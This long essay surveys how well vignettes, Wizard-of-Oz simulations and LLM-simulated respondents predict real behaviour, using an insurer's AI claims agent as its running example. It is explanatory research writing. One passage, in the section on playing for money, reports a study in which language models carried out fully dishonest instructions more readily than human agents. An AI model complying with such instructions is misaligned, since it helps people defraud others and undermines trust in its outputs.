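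The dispute matters for the insurer because whether a customer appeals probably depends more on how she feels about the refusal than on her general mood. If Levine and colleagues are right, she may predict that feeling quite well.

Even then, she may be wrong about what she will do. *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (Woodzicka and LaFrance, 2001) asked women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them sexually harassing questions, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. When the researchers staged such interviews, every woman answered every question, and more of them reported fear than anger. A refused insurance claim is much less threatening, but a claimant who still hopes for a payout also has a reason to stay polite.

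### The Swiss citizenship votes

The best evidence in favour of written scenarios comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities let residents vote on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. These votes were very nearly vignette experiments with real consequences, because voters received a leaflet with details such as each applicant's age, sex, origin, education and language skills, then accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot.

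In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recruited 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities for a survey experiment, reported in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015). Each citizen saw invented applicants, described with the same kinds of details, in one of five formats. The researchers also tried one format on students and staff at a Zurich university.

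In the real votes, an applicant's country of origin mattered far more than any other detail. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows, for each format, how far its estimates were from the real effects, in percentage points, and whether it detected this penalty.

| Format | Average error | Largest error | Penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin |
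|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | Found, at almost the right size |
| The same table, but choose one of the two | 4 | 21 | Found |
| Two applicants, each in a short paragraph | 3 | 15 | Found, but 5 to 8 points too small |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | Far too small |
| One applicant in a short paragraph | 4 | 17 | Missed |
| University sample, choose one of two | 7 | 28 | Missed |

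The average errors make the weaker formats look better than they were. Most of the 21 real effects were close to zero, so a survey could find no effects and still have a low average error. The single-paragraph format was off by only four points on average, but it missed the main reason voters rejected people. It was also the format most like the real leaflet, and probably the one social scientists use most.

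Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that seeing two applicants together made people pay more attention. With single paragraphs, 72% of respondents accepted everyone they saw, compared with 56% in the best format. No format accurately predicted the overall rejection rate. The best one predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, but they had rejected 37%.

This test was easier than one involving future technology would be, although Hainmueller and colleagues consider it hard because the subject was politically sensitive and more than ten years separated the votes from the survey. They analysed only respondents who said they had taken part in such votes, so these people were imagining something they had done before. The researchers also knew from the leaflets exactly what information voters had about each applicant. In contrast, no customer has ever dealt with the claims agent,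 and a researcher studying it has to guess which of its features customers will notice.

### The German employers

In a more recent test, survey answers did not match employers' behavior, even though the decision was again a familiar one. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German firms advertising apprenticeships. Firms invited applicants with Turkish names seven percentage points less often than those with German names. Eight weeks later, the researchers asked the same firms to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, this time telling them that the applicants were invented. In the 480 completed surveys, Turkish names made no significant difference.

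Employers have reason to hide ethnic discrimination, which is illegal, but the survey also mispredicted how they would treat university dropouts, which they had little reason to hide. Employers in the survey were five percentage points less likely to invite applicants who had dropped out of higher education than those who had never started it. In real hiring, dropouts were invited about three points more often, though that difference could be due to chance. The survey results matched real hiring no better when Forster and Neugebauer looked only at respondents who took their time, or only at those who seemed least concerned with making a good impression.

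The overall invitation rates, however, were close, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey. Some of this agreement may be luck, because the survey included less qualified applicants whom the researchers had not sent to real firms.

This result conflicts with the Swiss study less than it seems to, because the employers rated applicants one at a time before seeing them all on one page, and the single-applicant formats in Switzerland also missed or underestimated the penalty for foreign origin. Still, a researcher could easily have trusted Forster and Neugebauer's survey more than the Swiss study's table of hypothetical immigrants, since they used detailed application papers and questioned people who hire apprentices as part of their job.

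### Do participants say what the researcher wants to hear?

Demand effects are another possible reason for the gap between words and behaviour. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) measured these effects by creating them on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, they told some participants that they expected high responses and others that they expected low ones. Across 11 standard tasks, the two groups' responses differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers openly asked for a high or low response as a favour, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations.

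Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Telling them did not change the treatment effects. Even paying participants to confirm the hypothesis did not reliably change the effects.

An ordinary vignette gives readers a hint at most, so the smaller of de Quidt and colleagues' figures, 0.13 standard deviations, is the relevant one. For a yes-or-no question to which about a third of people answer yes, that is still roughly six percentage points, more than half of the invented ten-point gap in appeals. Mummolo and Peterson's results suggest that the real distortion in an online survey is usually smaller. Neither study shows what happens when the participant is in a room with the experimenter.

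### Rankings, effects and levels

Exaggeration, like a clumsy wording, cancels out of a treatment effect if it shifts both groups' answers equally. Let $h$ be the share of people who say they would appeal and $r$ the share who really do. The error in the treatment effect is then

$$(h_{\text{agent}} - h_{\text{human}}) - (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{human}}) = (h_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{agent}}) - (h_{\text{human}} - r_{\text{human}})$$

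The right-hand side is the exaggeration about the agent minus the exaggeration about the human handler.

In the invented example, 40% said they would appeal against the agent and 30% against the human. Suppose the real figures are 25% and 15%. The stated figures are then both too high, but the ten-point effect is correct. If instead half of those who say they would appeal do so, the real figures are 20% and 15%, and the effect shrinks to five points, though the agent still attracts more appeals. The effect reverses only if people exaggerate much more about the agent than about the human, perhaps because defying a machine is easy to picture. For example, if the real figures were 28% and 30%, the agent would attract fewer appeals than the human.

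Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, points out that measuring the bias in levels does not reveal which of these cases applies. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both a treatment and whether the stakes were real. In one, participants chose whether to buy yogurt, either from labels or in a virtual supermarket. Imaginary stakes raised purchases by 18 percentage points but changed the effect of the virtual supermarket by only about five points, which could be chance.

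In another study, people divided five euros with a stranger. They were about nine points more generous when the stakes were imaginary. Imaginary stakes also shifted the effect of describing the task as giving rather than taking by nearly ten points in the opposite direction. Both studies estimated this change in the effect imprecisely, so the yogurt study does not prove that the exaggeration cancelled out. Most research on hypothetical bias cannot settle the matter because it varies only whether the stakes are real.

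*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) makes a broader comparison, between five field studies of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) and four kinds of imaginary scenario written for each. The 20 scenario experiments had 16,071 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Prospects for using hypothetical nudges to approximate real behavior change*. The scenarios generally predicted the direction of a nudge's effect, but did not reliably predict its size.

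Rankings therefore have the most support, partly because a ranking can be right even when the estimated sizes are wrong. The evidence is best for large differences, such as the Swiss penalty for Turkish origin, though even a ranking can be wrong, as it was for the German employers. The sizes of treatment effects have some support, mainly from the better Swiss formats, and levels have the least. Levels were about right for everyday goods and for German invitations, but a researcher can't tell from a survey alone whether its levels are accurate.

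For the insurer, this means a survey is better for choosing between two versions of the agent than for deciding how many people to employ to handle appeals.

### Remedies when there is nothing to sell

The most direct remedy is to give people's choices real consequences. To save money, a researcher can tell participants that only one of their choices, drawn at random, will count. But Schmidt and Bijmolt note that every method of measuring what people will really pay requires a finished product. The insurer could instead attach real money to a similar choice, for example by offering a discount to customers who let existing software settle their small claims. This would provide evidence of real behaviour, but towards simpler software than the AI being studied.

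Other remedies change only the questionnaire, so they can be used for products that do not exist. A "cheap talk" script warns people that respondents tend to exaggerate and asks them to answer as if the choice were real. Researchers can also tell participants that their answers may influence a real decision, which an insurer can truthfully say if it means to use the results. Or they can ask people how sure they are and count a yes only if the person is confident. In *Understanding hypothetical bias*, Penn and Hu (2018) drew on 131 studies and found that all three remedies help to reduce the bias.

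*Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) reports strong evidence that the certainty question can remove the bias entirely or even overcorrect it. The result depends on how sure a person must be for their answer to count. For a product on sale, the researcher can try different cut-offs and see which one matches real purchases. For the claims agent, she would have to borrow a cut-off from some other product and hope that it fits.

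A more ambitious method, from Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues' *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, combines real choices with hypothetical answers. It allows for hypothetical bias that differs between treatments, and can work even with little or no real data on the treatment of interest. The insurer already knows how many customers appeal when human handlers refuse different kinds of claim. It could describe those refusals to a new group of people, work out how their answers relate to the real appeal rates, and use that relationship to adjust their answers about the agent. The adjustment would be right only if the link between what people say and what they do is the same for a machine's refusal as for a person's, and the insurer can't tell from its records whether it is.

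## What does acting out the technology add?

The insurer could also run a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which customers deal with what appears to be the claims agent but is a hidden person, rather than having to imagine the agent. Participants can complain to the agent, obey it or hang up on it, so the researcher can record behaviour as well as opinions. The results depend on how well the hidden person plays the agent, and on whether any human could do what the real agent will do.

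### The typist in the next room

In the early 1980s, IBM researchers Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz wanted to know whether a "listening typewriter" would help people write letters. No computer could yet take dictation reliably, so they faked one. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) describes how participants spoke into a microphone while a skilled typist in another room listened and typed their words onto a screen in front of them. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five. In 1983 Gould and his colleagues concluded that people would probably compose letters with such machines at least as efficiently as by handwriting or dictation, the usual methods at the time.

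Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had thought of the same method in 1975 and called it the "experimenter in the loop technique". Green and Wei-Haas trace the name "Wizard of Oz" to Jeff Kelley, a doctoral student there. When someone at a seminar asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter behind the curtain, Kelley replied that this was what happened to Dorothy in the Wizard of Oz. He used the method to build a calendar program that understood ordinary English. At first a hidden experimenter translated people's requests for the computer. Kelley then used those sessions to write software that gradually took over the work until the program ran by itself.

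The IBM typist may have slowed the listening typewriter down. Newell, Arnott and Dye (1987), in *A Full Speed Speech Simulation of Speech Recognition Machines*, note that a good typist types 60 to 70 words a minute, while people usually speak 150 to 200. Their group at the University of Dundee used an operator with a shorthand machine, who could keep up with speech. Murray, Arnott and colleagues (1990) reported in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* that the extra speed hardly helped. Students composed text at 10.9 words a minute by voice, about the same as Gould's inexperienced dictators, and at 17.9 by hand. In a later experiment, most participants dictated first and corrected afterwards, spending about five minutes on dictation and 17 on corrections.

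Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, report speeds for the real software that followed. The table compares them with the Dundee result, in words per minute.

| What took the dictation | Task | By voice | By the other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shorthand operator, 1990 | Composing a document | 10.9 | 17.9 (handwriting) |
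| Dictation software, 1999 | Copying text | 13.6 | 32.5 (keyboard and mouse) |
| Speech recognition on a phone, 2016 | Copying short phrases | 153 | 52 (phone keyboard) |

The Dundee simulation was a good guide to the first real products. Users of the 1999 software composed text at only 7.8 words a minute, and correcting errors by voice often caused new ones. In another study that Ruan and colleagues cite, seven of eight new users had stopped using their speech software after six months. By 2016, speech was nearly three times as fast as typing on a phone, at least for students copying phrases in a quiet room. Gould's optimism therefore looks more justified after 30 years than after 15. But by then hardly anyone was choosing between a computer and a pen, and no simulation from 1983 could have included the phone keyboards used for comparison in 2016.

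### Staging a complaint

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, by Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), is close to the study the insurer would need. In it, 179 Dutch speakers took problems with flights, parcels, holidays and phone contracts to what they believed was a chatbot. Eight students typed the chatbot's replies.

As a cover story, the researchers told participants by letter that they would chat with autonomous agents, but didn't mention their interest in participants' emotions. Each participant then had 12 conversations, lasting about an hour and a half in total. Both sides read a description of the problem beforehand, and participants received a fictional customer's details so that they would not reveal their own.

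The wizards had an hour of training. They wrote their own replies, but had to label each one with a strategy, such as apology or explanation, before sending it. They also had instructions to leave the customer in a positive, neutral or negative mood. Letting wizards write their own replies keeps the conversation natural, but a wizard who knows the hypothesis can steer the results toward it. In *Too good to be true* (2024), a study of why people refuse free gifts from a robot, the lead researcher was the only wizard, so he followed a detailed script and triggered prepared actions. An insurer could avoid the problem by hiring a wizard who doesn't know the hypothesis.

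Replies must also arrive at a believable speed. Green and Wei-Haas assigned common messages to single keys, and their students found that two wizards could answer faster than one. If the wizard and the participant typed at the same time, however, the software mixed their letters together on both screens.

Researchers need to plan a simulated system's mistakes as carefully as its correct answers. In *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* (2006), Vertanen had 24 people correct a dictation program that was only recording them. He chose its "errors" in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. A real program would have made more mistakes with some voices than with others, so he could not have separated the effect of the mistakes from the differences between speakers. People took 18% longer to read a sentence once they thought the computer was trying to recognise it, even before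 it had made any mistakes in that sentence. Similarly, the insurer could have the agent misread an invoice for a random half of the participants and see how many still accept the agent's decision.

Afterwards, researchers should ask participants whether they suspected that a human was replying. In Labat and colleagues' study, 44% of participants had not realised this, 30% had a slight suspicion, 21% had a strong one, and 5% were certain. Slow or uneven replies, sarcasm, spelling mistakes and emojis gave the wizards away, and a few wizards accidentally revealed that they were human. Excluding suspicious participants can bias the comparison. If a joking agent seems more human than a formal one, researchers will exclude more people from the joking group, and the two groups will no longer be alike.

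Finally, a second letter revealed the deception and gave participants seven days to withdraw their data.

The wizards found it easier to put customers in a bad mood than a good one. Conversations they steered towards a positive ending finished much like those they steered towards a neutral one. Customers often responded neutrally or gratefully to explanations and requests for information, but were often annoyed after apologies and expressions of empathy. The wizards chose when to apologise, and probably did so most to people who were already angry, so these results don't yet give an insurer good reason to tell its agent to stop apologising. Assigning apologies at random would show whether they cause the annoyance.

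Many studies have reported much less about their wizards. In 2012 Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots. Only 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand, and 3.7% reported measuring the wizard's errors. About 91% limited what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% limited what the wizard could perceive. This last omission may be the most serious, because a wizard who hears a customer's voice crack will understand it in a way that the eventual machine may not, and will choose a different button. Riek proposed rules for reporting such details, and some researchers now follow them. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), for example, states who played the wizard and reports that the researchers repeated one test after a robot malfunctioned.

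### An empty driver's seat and a robot boss

Some machines are easier to impersonate than a chatbot. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues at Stanford University disguised a driver as a car seat so that the car looked empty, then sent it past a crosswalk and around a traffic circle. The 67 people in the study had few problems with the car. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver but interacted with the car smoothly unless it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out.

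In the Moral Machine, people chose whom a driverless car should kill. The ghost driver experiment showed how pedestrians act when a seemingly driverless car approaches, which is a more common situation and puts their own safety at stake. It is good evidence that an apparently empty driver's seat does not by itself stop people from crossing. We can learn less from it about how people will act once they are used to driverless cars, because a hidden human was judging every gap and pedestrians had not yet learned whether such cars always give way.

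In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues tested obedience by having either a person or a small, secretly controlled humanoid robot tell participants to keep renaming computer files by hand, a job that became more and more tedious. Participants could leave whenever they liked, but the experimenter urged those who objected to continue. After 80 minutes, 86% of those with the human and 46% of those with the robot were still obeying. There were only 27 participants, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Even so, it seems unlikely that nearly half of the people reading a vignette would say they would rename files for 80 minutes because a small robot told them to.

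### A voice that gives its reasons

Acting can also reveal when people say one thing and think another. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors who, on 12 of the dilemmas, all gave the answer that most people would reject. Two further groups heard the unpopular answers from what they thought was an AI, but was actually a hidden assistant playing recordings of a robotic voice. For one of these groups, the recordings also included a sentence or two of moral philosophy.

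The AI voice that gave reasons influenced people more than the one that did not, by 0.80 standard deviations. Its influence did not differ significantly from that of the six actors, and Venerina and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, but groups of about 41 people are too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the reasoning voice and the actors runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 points on the study's conformity index, so the study could have missed a difference as large as the 0.31 points between the two AI voices.

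Participants answered each question aloud and then privately in writing. Among those who had heard the six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without. Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning may change people's minds in a lasting way, but they did not question the participants again later. A simpler explanation is that people had less need to pretend in front of a machine. One participant said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

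If the result holds for insurance, customers may accept more refusals from an agent that gives a reason, even a poor one. The insurer could test this by scripting refusals with a good reason, a poor reason and no reason, though a regulator might be more interested than the insurer in how customers respond to the poor reason.

### Help that was never there

In sham-AI studies, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them when neither an AI nor a hidden person is. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave word puzzles to 369 people in one experiment and 100 in another (*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, 2023). Participants who believed that an AI was adapting the puzzles to them expected to do better, and after finishing they still thought they had. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, although that may be partly because people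 who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

Lowering those expectations proved difficult. In a 2024 study, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that the AI would make them worse at a task of telling letters apart, but those participants still expected to do well with it.

So when people praise a mock-up, they may be praising what they have heard about AI, and this part of their reaction will change as AI's reputation does. A researcher can measure this part by changing only the label. The insurer could have the same hidden handler send the same refusals, signing them as an AI agent for half the customers and as a person for the rest. Unlike readers of a vignette, both groups would get replies with the same speed and wording, though they might still make different assumptions about appeals.

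### Playing for money

An experiment can also use a real but much simpler machine and pay people according to their choices. Many of these experiments use games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by exploiting the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they exploit each other. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play it repeatedly with a person or a bot, and told some of them the truth about their partner and others a lie. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people thought the bot was human. Playing many rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove people's bias against bots.

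In the nine experiments of *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), participants expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human would. They still repaid its cooperation less often than a human's, so distrust did not explain the difference. A customer might similarly trust the claims agent to be fair and still add an undamaged carpet to the claim, which a survey about trust in AI would miss.

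The customer may also have her own AI lie for her. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were. When they only had to set the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could profit from a lie without stating one, and between 12% and 16% were honest.

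Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for language models and for human agents. The models were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask the models to cheat more. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

A game cannot show that tax fraud will rise, so it is premature for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development to count this work as foresight about a likely increase. Participants face no penalty for misreporting a die roll, whereas a false tax return or insurance claim can lead to prosecution. The comparison between interfaces is more useful. It gives an insurer that accepts claims from customers' AI agents reason to worry about an agent with a setting for "get me the most money", and the insurer could require customers to confirm each item themselves.

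### What a hidden person can't do

A hidden handler can't read a long policy in a second, recall every similar claim the company has paid, or talk to 10,000 customers on the night of a storm. But these abilities are what would make the agent worth buying, and customers may react more strongly to them than to how polite it sounds.

A researcher can fake some of these capabilities by preparing material in advance. If she writes the burst-pipe case herself, she can plant an invoice that doesn't match the photographs, and the wizard can point out the mismatch as soon as the customer uploads the invoice. She can also give the wizard the customer's answers to a questionnaire from weeks before, so that the agent seems to know a lot about him. The illusion lasts only while the conversation stays on the prepared subjects.

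Several wizards can divide the work. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of passers-by who met a robot that seemed unsure what to do, one researcher drove the robot while another listened to the public over a video call and chose the robot's replies from a list. The equipment wizards use can also change the results. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Torubarova, Miniota and Pereira (2026) had five people with stage experience play a robot head in 75 five-minute conversations with 25 users. Sometimes the wizards chose prepared lines from a menu, and sometimes they wore a headset that passed their voice and facial expressions to the robot. Users preferred the robot when the wizards wore the headset. The longest silences came when wizards used the menu and could read only a transcript of what the user said. A company that tested only one of these set-ups might attribute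 to the robot effects that came from the wizard's controls.

A language model can supply the speed and play the agent for many people at once. Fang, Arechiga and colleagues (2024), in *On LLM Wizards*, propose testing the model on simulated participants before letting it talk to real people. In their first study, GPT-4 played both a chatbot and the person it was talking to. In some conversations, the chatbot tried to persuade the simulated person to buy an electric car, give to charity or replace household equipment with electric versions. The 131 conversations contained almost nothing offensive, but some went off course, and the messages became more alike as the conversations continued. The messages were also very cheerful, with those from the persuading chatbot averaging 0.73 for positive feeling on a scale from −1 to 1. A wizard this cheerful would need firm instructions before it could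 refuse a claim convincingly.

Later models are far more capable than GPT-4, and using one as the wizard changes the kind of study, because participants who believe they are talking to an AI are now right. But the researcher has less control over what the model says, and the model has only today's abilities, so it can be a worse guide than a well-briefed human to abilities that no model has yet.

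None of these remedies lets a laboratory show what customers do once the same agent has refused half their street.

### Wizards who never leave

Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, complains that robotics researchers have largely forgotten that Kelley meant to make himself unnecessary. They use a wizard to supply an ability that robots lack, such as working out what other people believe, and publish a study of how users respond. Then most move on to the next study without trying to build the ability. Thill says that because a person can play any robot in any scenario, researchers can run these studies without a good reason to think that such a robot will exist. He points out that researchers have studied how people would like a robot waiter to behave, but the ones now in restaurants seem to be based on little of this work, and customers mostly try to get their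 food off the tray before the robot leaves.

Thill is mainly worried about the progress of robotics. Researchers who only want to predict public reactions can fairly reply that building the robot is someone else's job, but they then lose a useful check. Each time Kelley replaced part of the wizard's work with code, he could see whether people still interacted with the program as they had with him. If nobody makes that replacement, nobody learns whether the wizard behaved as the real machine would. Thill's objection is also stronger against a wizard playing a robot friend with deep insight into human feelings than against a hidden claims handler, because companies are trying hard to build AI agents that do office work, and these may well arrive.

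### First impressions

Most of these studies last minutes or hours, while a policyholder may deal with the same insurer for decades. People may enjoy a talking machine, or struggle with it, because it is new. Murray and colleagues had five retired executives use the listening typewriter for up to ten sessions. Only half of their commands worked in the first session, and more did by the last. Their opinion of it also rose slightly, from "a little better than writing" to "better than writing", although they composed at an average of 4.6 words a minute, roughly a quarter of the speed at which the students had written by hand. The three who finished all ten sessions enjoyed the challenge of mastering the machine, but an office is unlikely to buy one for that reason.

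Hearing other people's opinions can also weaken a first impression. Newell and colleagues describe an experiment in which potential customers watched a video of someone apparently using a listening typewriter. They valued the typewriter much more just after the video than after discussing it as a group. The insurer could do something similar cheaply by bringing participants together after their calls with the agent and asking again whether they would appeal. It should also have some of them make a second and third claim over several weeks.

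### Lying to participants

Wizard-of-Oz studies usually deceive participants. Ethics committees allow this if the risk is low and participants learn the truth afterwards and can withdraw. Labat and colleagues met these conditions, though they designed a third of their conversations to end badly. Consent is harder to get in field studies. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a ghost driver has not agreed to take part, and researchers can ask for consent only afterwards.

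Wizards are at risk as well as participants. They may find it upsetting to frustrate strangers all afternoon, and ethics reviews generally don't consider the researchers. In a claims study, the wizard would have to turn down one person after another, including some who have been through a real flood.

Deception also reduces participants' trust. People who learn that a student was playing the "AI" in one experiment will be harder to fool in the next, and may suspect honest researchers too. If an insurer ran the experiment, a customer who took part might reasonably wonder whether a person or an AI is reading her next claim.

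Telling participants about the hidden operator would avoid deceiving them, but it can change the results. Murray and colleagues told half the participants in their first experiment about the operator and let the rest believe that the machine was automatic. Those who knew rated the system higher and were more impressed by it. If a language model held the conversation, the insurer could at least tell customers truthfully that they were talking to an AI. But if a hidden handler still made the decisions, the insurer would be deceiving customers about who had refused their claim, and it wants to measure how they react to a refusal by an AI.

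## Can AI-simulated people stand in for real ones?

A language model can play both the claims agent and the customer. Instead of recruiting people, the insurer could describe a customer to a model, add the story of the burst pipe and ask what that customer would do. The model can answer for thousands of customers in an afternoon, and nobody has to deceive or upset anyone. Researchers have compared simulated answers with real people's in opinion surveys, elections and many experiments, and have found the simulated ones useful for some purposes and misleading for others.

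### Making a simulated sample

The researcher starts with a profile for each simulated respondent, such as a woman of 58 who left school at 16, rents a flat in Leeds and once had a claim for a stolen bicycle refused. The profiles usually come from population statistics or a real survey, so that the sample has the right mix of ages, incomes and regions. Each prompt combines one profile with one version of the scenario and asks whether this person would appeal. The model can give a single answer or a probability for each possible answer.

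As in an ordinary vignette experiment, half of the simulated customers read about the AI agent and half about the human handler. The same simulated customer can also read both versions, because the model starts afresh each time, so the first story can't influence the answer to the second. Simulated customers answer alone unless the researcher builds a society of simulated people who influence one another.

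In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of this research, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note that even minor rewordings of a prompt can change a model's answers. A careful researcher therefore tries several wordings and more than one model, and chooses which to use before seeing any human answers.

### Twins

A profile like the one above describes thousands of women, whereas a digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an encouraging early study in which researchers made twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with a relative accuracy of 85%.

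Relative accuracy compares how often a twin matches a person's answers with how often the person repeats those answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time and their twins matched them 68% of the time (invented numbers), the relative accuracy would be 68 divided by 80, or 85%. This is a fair way to score a twin, since nobody can expect it to match a person's answers more often than the person does.

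Other results are much weaker. A study by Peng and colleagues (2025), included in the online list *synthetic respondents*, covered 164 outcomes in 19 experiments. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated was only 0.20, where 0 means the answers were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) reports on another study in which twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they simulated.

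High accuracy and a low correlation can go together. Suppose 80 of 100 customers would accept a refusal (again an invented figure). A twin that accepts every refusal would be right about 80% of the customers, but it wouldn't help identify the 20 who would appeal, and those are the customers the insurer most wants to know about.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared respondents simulated by four models with a lookup table of what people of the same age, sex, education and other demographic traits usually answer. The models were given only this kind of demographic information. On American attitudes, they at best matched the table's accuracy. On values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table, and using larger models did not solve the problem. Simulations of individuals built from long interviews might do better, but anyone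 selling them should have to show that they are more accurate than the table.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on particular data. One group did this with 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. On experiments the model had not seen, its predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the human spread than before this training. Hullman and colleagues cite the makers of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, who say it can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". But an experiment on the claims agent could be described in natural language and still differ from the experiments Centaur was trained on.

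### Seventy survey experiments

The strongest evidence for simulated respondents comes from a 2026 *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychologist at Harvard. Her team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in all. They asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to answer as such samples would under each experimental condition, and used its answers to predict 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

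An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85 across the 476 effects then in the archive. But a correlation measures only whether larger predictions went with larger real effects. If every prediction were twice the real effect, the correlation would still be 1. GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large, so an insurer whose simulation shows a 20-point gap in appeals should expect the real gap to be smaller.

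The model's predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second archive of 15 megastudies, large trials that test many treatments at once. The correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Treatments in a megastudy are often different ways of reaching the same goal, so their effects may be similar and hard to rank. An insurer using simulated people to choose between similar refusal letters would face the same difficulty.

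Simulations also produce effects that experiments on people do not. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used several models to simulate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both of these maximum rates, a significant result from it would be almost no help in predicting whether people would show the effect.

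This makes simulation more useful for choosing what to test than for replacing the test. The insurer could try dozens of explanations for a refusal on simulated customers, then test the most promising few on real customers. Some of those will fail, and some explanations that did badly in simulation may work, so the insurer should also test a few of the latter.

### Has the model already read the results?

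Researchers usually test simulated respondents by asking them questions that real people have already answered. This is convenient but risky, because the answers may be in the model's training text, which includes newspaper reports of polls, scientific papers and discussions of famous experiments. Researchers can't tell whether a model is recalling a published result or predicting how people would respond until they ask it about something new.

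This threat, called memorisation, is especially serious for research on future technologies, where a model has nothing to recall. Of 53 studies in an earlier review that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions. That study, a working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for experiments that had not been published or posted by the end of GPT-4's training data, so memory can't explain most of GPT-4's success.

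Another way to rule out memory is to test models on old data that never became public. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a 2010 survey experiment about buying instant noodles in Korea. Participants saw 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift for one of three brands. Most of the ten models tested predicted well how the promotions would shift people's choice of brand, with a correlation of 0.96 for the best model.

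The models were poor at predicting whether people would buy any noodles. Four of the ten bought noodles under every promotion. None predicted purchase rates as accurately as simply guessing the overall human rate for every promotion. The models also misjudged how many packets people would buy, and asking them to reason before answering made their answers match the human ones less closely.

### The Baltimore test

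The surest way to rule out that a model is recalling human answers is to record its predictions before those answers exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did this in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), using an annual survey of residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. They built a simulated twin of each of the 1,271 people who had answered in 2025 by giving GPT-4.1 that person's demographic details and answers to 258 questions. The twins then answered 22 questions new to the 2026 survey. The researchers publicly registered these predictions on July 8, 2026, before the survey began, and 1,161 residents later answered it.

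Bafna and colleagues tested whether twins could help choose survey questions by checking whether they put the questions in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted and real orders are identical. The last column of the table shows how well one random half of the real respondents predicted the other half, which gives a rough ceiling for any method.

| What the twins had to rank the 22 questions by | Twins and real people | Two halves of the real sample |
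|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance (how much answers differ between people) | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
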